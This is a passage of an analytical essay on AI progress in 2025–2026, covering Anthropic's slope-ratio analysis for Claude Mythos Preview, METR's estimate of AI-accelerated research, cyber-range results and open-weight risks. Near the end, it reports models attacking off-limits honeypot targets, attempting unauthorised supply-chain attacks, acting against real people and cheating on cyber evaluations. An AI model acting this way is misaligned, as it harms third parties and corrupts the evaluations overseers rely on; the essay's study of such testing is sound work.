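Amodei rejected both conclusions. DeepSeek reportedly had a mix of three types of chip. The H100 had been banned since its release, so any that DeepSeek owned were probably smuggled, but the H800 was legal until October 2023 and the H20 was still legal in January 2025. DeepSeek could therefore have bought many of its chips lawfully. Amodei also thought the restrictions were meant to stop China from acquiring millions of chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to hide than a $1 billion purchase.

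This is a good argument that R1 did not prove the restrictions useless. It is weaker support for Amodei's further claim that the restrictions were working, which relied on an unconfirmed list of DeepSeek's chips. One model trained on tens of thousands of chips could not show what would happen when the best models needed millions. Amodei wanted the H20 chip banned too, but in August 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell it to China.

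Later releases are better evidence about the gap between the two countries. If R1 had been the start of a leap, DeepSeek's next models should have caught up with the frontier or passed it. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were similar to frontier models from late 2024, so the company was still more than six months behind. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still only some months behind the strongest American ones, though Amodei had expected that it would soon become harder for several companies to produce good reasoning models.

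### When the first alarm is false

The market shock over R1 lost its force as an argument about chips, but people may still be tempted to cite GPT-2. Because little of the harm OpenAI warned about in 2019 occurred, they can use that one false alarm as a reason to ignore later warnings, including Anthropic's when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Suppose AI will pass through five levels of capability, and a certain harm might begin at any of them or never. A forecaster considers all six possibilities equally likely, which puts the chance that the harm eventually happens at five in six, or 83%. If the first level then turns out to be harmless, five possibilities remain, and the harm still happens in four of them. The chance that it eventually happens therefore falls only to 80%, while the chance that it begins at the second level rises from 17% to 20%.

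A longer run of false alarms should count for more. If the first four levels are all harmless, only the fifth level and "never" remain, and the chance of harm falls to 50%. The sceptics of 2019 therefore deserved some credit for being right about GPT-2, and more each time a stronger model also proved harmless. But the example assumes that the forecaster would notice the harm. Six years passed between GPT-2's announcement and the estimate that language models were writing half of spam, and no single release in between marked the point when OpenAI's warning came true.

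## Claude Mythos Preview and the test for a new trend

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, but the model was also a large step forward in general capability. It came two months after Claude Opus 4.6, yet its gain over that model on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, was about as large as the company's models had previously made in six months. That could have been a lucky measurement, a one-time gain or the start of faster progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, introduced the slope ratio as a way to look for faster progress.

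### How the slope ratio works

The slope ratio is the rate at which Anthropic's scores rose after a chosen date, divided by the rate before it. A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled.

Anthropic calculates the AECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then plots its own models' scores against their release dates. Each model appears once, with its best score at any reasoning or effort setting, and only if it beat all of Anthropic's earlier models. By the company's count, eight models up to and including Opus 4.6 qualified.

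Next, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores before a breakpoint and another to the scores after it. It did this three times, with the break at a different one of the three models before Mythos Preview each time. The table shows the lowest and highest results, in AECI points a year.

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
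| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

To estimate the error in each score, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It also tried removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It described the ratio as relatively stable in these trials, but wrote in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method.

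Another check, a walk-forward analysis, recalculated the index for each past release date using only the data available then. If every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out, the same result for Mythos Preview would not be unusual. This is a good way to test for false alarms, but Anthropic did not report the result.

None of these checks can make up for a shortage of hard tests. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depended on the few harder ones. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

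### Why one model gives such a wide range

The slope before the break is almost the same in both rows of the table, so the difference in the ratios comes from the later line. With a break at Opus 4.6, that line depends on one new model, Mythos Preview, released 61 days after the break. A one-point error in its score therefore changes the slope by 365/61, or about six points a year. With a break at Opus 4.5, the later line covers 134 days and also includes Opus 4.6, so the same error changes the slope by only two to three points a year.

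If Mythos Preview's true score was two points below the measured one, the ratio would be about 3.5 instead of 4.3 at the later break, and about 1.5 instead of 1.86 at the earlier one. If Anthropic had instead announced the same model a month later with the same measured score, the ratio at the Opus 4.6 break would have been 2.9.

Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend line whichever breakpoint Anthropic used, but the company wrote that it did not know whether the change in slope would continue.

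### Anthropic's reasons for ruling out AI as the cause

The ratio mattered to Anthropic because of a threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers, or if it roughly doubles the pace of AI progress by automating research. Anthropic reasoned that if progress had not sped up, AI could not be speeding it up, although AI could be making up for a slowdown from other causes. Once the ratio showed a bend, Anthropic had to look for the cause.

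It concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, mainly because staff used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. It also gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace.

One reason was that a gain in staff productivity produces a much smaller gain in research progress. In an internal survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what staff reported.

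Greenblatt disputed that estimate in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt measures uplift as if employees did everything faster, including thinking and meetings, but had no AI. The model has two steps:

algorithmic progress = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

overall progress = 2/3 × algorithmic progress + 1/3

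The final third of overall progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. With experiment compute unchanged, a fourfold labour speed-up makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress takes a 5.3-fold labour speed-up, and a 40-fold speed-up would make overall progress more than five times as fast.

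Greenblatt was unsure of the exponents and thought the labour exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Across that range, doubling progress takes a labour speed-up of about 4 to 21 times. Anthropic's figure of 40 is above all of these values, so the company's margin of safety was probably much smaller than it believed.

Greenblatt also doubted that the true uplift was fourfold. He guessed it was about 1.55 times, which would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. The survey was an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey behind Anthropic's earlier risk report on Opus 4.6 for its small sample and framing, and because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

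By July, Anthropic had also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implied an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa, a METR researcher, was giving a personal opinion that some colleagues did not share.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. It concluded that they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic did not publish the details because they could help competitors, but it told external reviewers more.

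Greenblatt's formula supports this conclusion. Opus 4.6 was the best model Anthropic had released before Mythos Preview, and the median estimate from staff in February was that it made them about twice as productive. That would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is too little to explain even the lower slope ratio.

Anthropic also argued that the ratio is based on past progress, whereas the threshold concerns the future. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI help came from earlier models. Nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute to later models.

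This is correct about what the slope measures, but Greenblatt replied that the inference "seems backward". If weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more. The lag is therefore a reason for more concern about Mythos Preview, because its effect would appear in the scores only after the company had used it to build later models.

The remaining reason concerned claims by some staff, in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, because it had followed up only positive claims and could have missed contributions that nobody had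 reported. Many small time savings could also speed up research without any single discovery.

### Todd's rival explanations

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations for Mythos Preview's jump:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the public index.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times as large.
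- AI was learning general skills for long projects, such as planning and correcting its own errors, which would keep making progress faster.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could advance three times as fast.

Todd considered the first two most plausible but could not rule out the others. The productivity explanation failed because a labour speed-up of about 1.6 times would raise the pace of progress only about 1.2 times.

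Catching up could also explain why outside analysts who converted Mythos Preview's score to the public ECI scale found it about on trend. A model can be well above its own company's trend and still be close to the industry's, as with Gemini 4 Argon. The indices also differ in content. Todd suspected that Anthropic's had more programming and agentic tasks, and gave it more weight because those skills matter more for automating AI research.

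Todd listed five indicators to watch over the next three months: Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon, the ECI scores of the next one or two big releases, Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of AI uplift, and the price of computing power.

The revenue indicator has the same catch-up problem as the benchmarks. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew any faster than before. The price of computing power had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. More productive AI could cause this, but so could a temporary shortage of chips.

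The time horizon was hard to use. Todd estimated from the AECI that Mythos Preview would reach about 40 hours at 50% success and six hours at 80%. METR's interval for the 50% horizon of an early version was 8.5 to 55 hours, wide enough to include both Todd's 40 hours and the 12 hours METR had measured for Opus 4.6. Later ECI scores and better estimates of uplift were more informative.

### What later models showed

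Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line fitted to the models up to Opus 4.6, within the error bars of the old trend. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 less than one month ahead.

In the Mythos Preview system card, the slope for the same period had been 15.7. Anthropic had probably changed the benchmarks or the fitting method, so even the old trend was uncertain by a couple of points a year.

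Opus 4.7's score fits the idea that Mythos Preview's size gave it a one-time advantage, but it is weak evidence about whether research had sped up. Mythos Preview could not have contributed much to another model in the nine days after its announcement, although staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, because only models that set a new record count towards it and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview.

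Evidence from the following months pointed to faster progress. Mowshowitz gives a slope ratio of about 1.7 from a later system card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models. He accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

Kaplan's published AECI scores allow a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November 2026. The table projects the first score forward to mid-November 2026 using the slopes from the Mythos Preview system card.

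| Assumption | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| Old pace throughout | 167 |
| One-time gain of 5.8 points, then the old pace | 173 |
| Faster pace since Opus 4.5 (ratio of 1.86) | 180 |
| Faster pace since Opus 4.6 (ratio of 4.3) | 208 |
| Fable 5.2's actual score | 179 |

The ratio of 1.86 predicts the score almost exactly, while the ratio of 4.3 gives a prediction that is far too high. The close match is partly luck, because the check assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was exactly on the old line, and Anthropic may have changed the index between April and November. But even with errors of a few points, the highest prediction would still be wrong. A one-time gain explains only about half of the distance above the old line, and Anthropic's best internal model, at 186.3, was even further above it.

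A forecaster who took the ratio of 4.3 literally in April would have predicted far too high a time horizon. If the horizon had been doubling every four months, a pace 4.3 times as fast would double it every four weeks. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, it would have reached thousands of hours by November, when Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

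By August 2026, Anthropic's estimate of the AI speed-up was close to its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that month's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

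METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and two is negligible compared with the measurement error. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

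METR reviewed the risk report as part of its larger October assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

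*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR reported that the company made extensive redactions, with the stated aim of withholding information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

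According to AP (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower. It covered only well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far it applied to other work. The table shows how the estimated slope ratio depended on the method. All figures compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

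| METR's estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, with the redacted evidence | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's record might be the better guide. If Anthropic was catching up with other developers, a possibility Todd had considered in April, the effect would be similar.

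The main estimate is very close to the 1.86 that Anthropic found with a break at Opus 4.5, which came out a month after METR's chosen break date. The extra models made the evidence much stronger but barely changed the estimate. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

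### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applied only to October 2026. It thought other factors had probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That counts against Todd's second explanation for the trend as a whole, although Mythos Preview could still have benefited from an unusually large training run.

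Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much AI must be speeding up researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress through better algorithms. Algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than that, perhaps two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, the labour speed-up must be roughly the square of this, or four to nine times. Researchers who work faster also use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra estimated that keeping up the new pace now takes a labour speed-up of about 10 times.

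Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12. That matches Cotra's estimate but is far below the 40 that Anthropic had thought necessary for a doubling. If METR is right about the pace and its cause, either the staff underestimated their uplift or Anthropic's April calculation was much too reassuring. The second is more likely because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR found in its experiment with programmers.

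Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit for that acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, speeding up labour fourfold makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast if experiment compute stays the same. If experiment compute also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast, and almost half of the gain, measured in doublings, comes from the compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration.

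METR's finding about training compute does not answer this objection, because experiments are a separate use of compute. But part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had enabled researchers to use it, AI also indirectly caused the gain from it. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because a company that runs short of chips would lose that part of the gain.

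In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) assumes instead that only labour has sped up. If so, Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of computing power will stop AI from accelerating research, though a shortage could still slow progress later. Davidson also points out that some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. People who doubt that AI labour caused the acceleration should give more weight to that explanation, because something must have caused it.

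Outsiders cannot settle this dispute while the evidence behind the 80% figure remains secret. There is stronger evidence for the increase in pace than for its cause, because Anthropic has published scores for many of its models.

### Was the April warning right?

The slope ratio correctly indicated in April that progress had sped up, though its upper figure was far too high. Progress continued at roughly the lower of the two rates. Todd was also right that there was too little evidence to be sure. It was reasonable to treat Mythos Preview as a probable outlier while the later line depended so heavily on one model, but a reader who did so would have needed to change their mind by the autumn.

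Anthropic may have been right about what produced Mythos Preview. METR's account of late 2025 also includes causes other than AI, and even the staff's own estimates of uplift from earlier models were too low to explain the jump. The cause could then have changed during 2026, as Anthropic's researchers began working with Mythos Preview and its successors.

Anthropic's expectations were less accurate. In April it thought that AI could drive a dramatic acceleration only if it could replace many senior researchers or had extreme abilities in some core area of research. In October METR found that AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, yet METR attributed most of a doubling in pace to AI. METR had already criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report in May for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating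 it.

Mythos Preview's score did not justify concluding in April that AI was already doubling the pace of research, although people who drew that conclusion were closer to the truth about the following months than Anthropic was. The score showed that Anthropic had made unusually fast progress, but only evidence from inside the company could show why.

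## When one model is enough to act on, whatever the trend

In April 2026, a forecaster could reasonably wait for more releases before deciding whether AI progress had sped up, but a company whose software Claude Mythos Preview could break into had less time. The threat to the company depended on what the model could already do, whether or not the model was ahead of the trend.

Suppose a harm becomes possible when a model scores 100 on some scale, and the frontier normally rises by 10 points with each release. The table shows three possible releases.

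| Previous best | Trend predicts | New model scores | Compared with the trend | Harm possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 85 | 15 points ahead | No |
| 92 | 102 | 102 | On trend | Yes |
| 95 | 105 | 101 | 4 points behind | Yes |

The model that scores 85 would attract the most attention and change forecasts, but it is the only one of the three that people wouldn't need defences against yet.

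Real thresholds are less sharp, because a model that completes an attack once in ten attempts for $10,000 is less of a threat than one that always succeeds for $100. But success rates and costs still describe the level a model has reached, so an analyst can measure them without a trend line.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview's hacking ability

Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests and had been launched publicly without leading to a catastrophe.

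Two outside analyses reached very different estimates of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. In May, *How good is Mythos?* pooled the public cyber results and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind the ECI. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

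Much of the difference comes from which version of the model people tested. Some early results were for a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through its development, and that checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing's partners received in April was much stronger.

The analyses also differed on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past software flaws on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. These similar scores were the May analysis's best evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspected that the benchmark was nearly saturated and that flawed task descriptions kept scores well below 100%. If so, CyberGym could not separate the two models. Harder benchmarks released later did separate them.

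Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to the April version, though its interval is wide because it depends heavily on a few hard tests. It also mainly covers exploit development, which is turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious recorded flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also funded a much larger search. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real.

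If the sceptics were right that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, its capabilities were weaker evidence that progress had jumped, but the present risk was more worrying because the public could already use GPT-5.5.

### What AISI's simulated networks showed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, is built around industrial control systems. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents the network of a company doing sensitive research.

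| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

The results for The Last Ones show how a modest advance can cross an important line. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and the early Mythos checkpoint an average of 22. *How good is Mythos?* adds that Opus 4.6 reached step 28 in its best attempt, and argues that finishing the range was therefore not a large jump. That is a fair point about the pace of progress, but an attacker controls the network only after completing all 32 steps.

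Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be chance. But a single complete success still shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions.

Those conditions were easy in the two older ranges. AISI had planted weaknesses in the networks, nobody was trying to stop the model, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

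AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps to answer that question, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models received a goal but no hints about how to reach it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, which early testers had called unreliable at ordinary work, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve successes in 12 attempts suggest a true success rate of at least 78% on this network.

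Other networks could be harder or easier. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's reservations. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that because of the setup error, the models started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The test therefore cannot show whether they could break in from outside or avoid detection. No human attackers took part, so the popular comparison between five months of building and five hours of hacking does not show that AI is faster than they are.

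AISI also warned against reading the results as an upper limit. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Success on a cyber range is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it.

### Why a general index can hide a jump in one domain

A general index averages over many kinds of task. If hacking tests make up a tenth of an index, and a new model is seven months ahead of the trend in hacking and exactly on trend in everything else, it will be about three weeks ahead on the index. The figures for Mythos Preview look similar. *How good is Mythos?* estimated that the model was about one month ahead of trend on the public ECI, compared with Epoch AI's figure of seven months on the cyber index.

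A small general improvement can also produce a large change in one domain when success requires many steps in a row. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one 95% of the time. It will complete the whole attack 19% of the time (0.95^32). If the next model completes each step 98% of the time, its success rate on the whole attack rises to 52%. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of three points, while successful attacks would nearly triple. In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others and a model can often try again, but long tasks are still sensitive to small gains in reliability.

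GPT-6 Astra made jumps of this size on several hacking tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59% on attacks that a model must carry out from start to finish. On challenges involving real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% for easy challenges and from 17% to 39% for hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

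Even a cyber index can hide differences within its field. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index is devoted to defence, and the early Mythos checkpoint's score on it was almost exactly on trend.

### Abilities that grow after release

The level evaluators measure also depends on the computing power and tools they give the model. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again after an error. A better scaffold can raise the success rate without any change to the model.

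AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows how large these effects can be. To keep results comparable over the years, AISI limited each attempt at its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens and used a simple scaffold. Under those limits, it estimated in February 2026 that models' time horizon, the length of task they could complete 80% of the time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. When AISI removed the token limit, the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a time horizon. On the cyber ranges, where the limit was 100 million tokens, performance was still rising when the tokens ran out.

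Limits like these are reasonable for drawing a trend line, because every model faces them. But attackers won't follow them, so results obtained under them are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could achieve with a human expert guiding them, though many attackers would use them that way.

A safety judgement made on launch day can become out of date even if the model stays the same. If a developer controls access to the model, it can test again when better tools appear and tighten the safeguards if necessary.

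### Published weights cannot be recalled

A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download, change and run the model. Open weights let users keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and study how it works. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. People with the weights can often undo training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

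The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less dangerous before release, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November.

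The filtering may have worked as intended but achieved little, because much of what a hacker needs is ordinary skill in programming and problem-solving. It may also be reversible. AISI found in October that filtering the training data of open protein models was effective, but that the effect would not necessarily survive further training by someone who downloaded them. Those were biological models, so the finding is only a reason to check whether further training can also undo filtering for hacking.

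How much Kimi K3.1 Pro helps an attacker without access to a closed model depends on how much better it is than the previous model they could download, not on how it compares with the frontier. Anyone comparing it with the frontier would probably have found it unremarkable, since the best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones.

The trend still helps estimate how long defenders have to prepare. In July, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four to five months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 was up to seven months behind. During most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a gap of four to seven months holds, an open model will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not show whether open models would reproduce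 the recent jumps. Open models may also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

Restricting open models would have downsides too. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) for 28 July, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the heads of Anthropic and Nvidia warned against a US crackdown after an earlier Moonshot model surprised Washington. A less drastic option is for the developer to offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights after more testing. Users would wait a few weeks longer for the weights, but the developer could still withhold them if the model proved dangerous.

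### Does misbehaviour in one model predict the next?

Capability usually carries over from one generation to the next, so if one model can break into a network, its successors probably can too. Published evidence shows a much less regular pattern for misbehaviour.

In OpenAI's honeypots, GPT-6 Astra never went for the off-limits targets that GPT-5.6 Sol had often attacked. In September, however, AISI reported that Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software or services that the real target relies on. An analyst who had seen only one of these tests would have concluded that misbehaviour was falling or rising, depending on which test it was.

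One possible explanation is that OpenAI corrected the behaviour it knew about from the Hugging Face incident. Training a model to avoid one kind of misconduct may not teach it to avoid others. The two tests also differ in many ways, so the contrast could have a more mundane cause.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In one of AISI's own tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. In July it had reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to check how a model earned a high score.

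Similar misconduct in models from different developers suggests a shared cause, such as training methods that reward a model for reaching its goal. This recurrence is a good reason to test every new model for misconduct seen in earlier ones. But nobody can fit a trend without running the same test on many generations, and Astra's results show that the rate can change a lot in a single release. One model's result therefore can't establish how often its successor will misbehave, and even a clean result is a poor reason to skip the successor's test.

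### The costs of false alarms and misses

People who act on every alarming result will often act unnecessarily. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year, one of which is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. On average, the test will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be false.

Whether to act anyway depends on the costs. Let the cost of restricting a model be 1. The table shows the average yearly cost of three policies: ignoring the test, restricting every flagged model, and restricting a model only if an independent second test flags it too.

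| Cost of missing a dangerous model | Ignore the test | Act on one alarm | Act on two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 | 10.5 |

When missing a dangerous model does only twice as much harm as a restriction, acting on every alarm is worse than ignoring the test. When it does ten times as much harm, acting on every alarm is far better than doing nothing, but a second test improves the result. Above 20 times, acting on the first alarm is best, because the second test will wrongly clear some dangerous models. The example assumes that retesting is free and that the two tests make unrelated errors, since two tests with the same flaw would be little better than one.

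Nobody knows the true costs, and events in 2026 have done little to clarify them. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the US and the UK, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin reported in September that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that attacks had not risen comparably. The warning may have exaggerated the danger, or the patches and the limits on access to the strongest models may have prevented attacks.

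The US government's action on GPT-5.6 is just as hard to judge. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* for 26 June, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to give the model to a short list of trusted partners before a wider release. Anthropic had suspended its most capable models nearly two weeks earlier under regulatory pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which might suggest that the caution was unnecessary. But the model could still have been dangerous to weakly defended networks, and its behaviour in the honeypots was a separate reason for concern.

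Defensive measures can also cause damage. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, pointed out that a faulty patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect. He therefore advised organisations to start with low-risk uses of AI in their defences, such as summarising threat reports.

The amount of evidence needed should depend on how disruptive the response is and how easily people can undo it. When the Zero Energy results came out, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risks, and one test was enough to justify that because it causes little disruption. Withdrawing a model that many people rely on is far more disruptive, so a second test is usually worthwhile. AISI needed only four days in November to test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and a developer that has not yet released a model can hold it back for that long.

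## How safety frameworks and laws weigh a release against the trend

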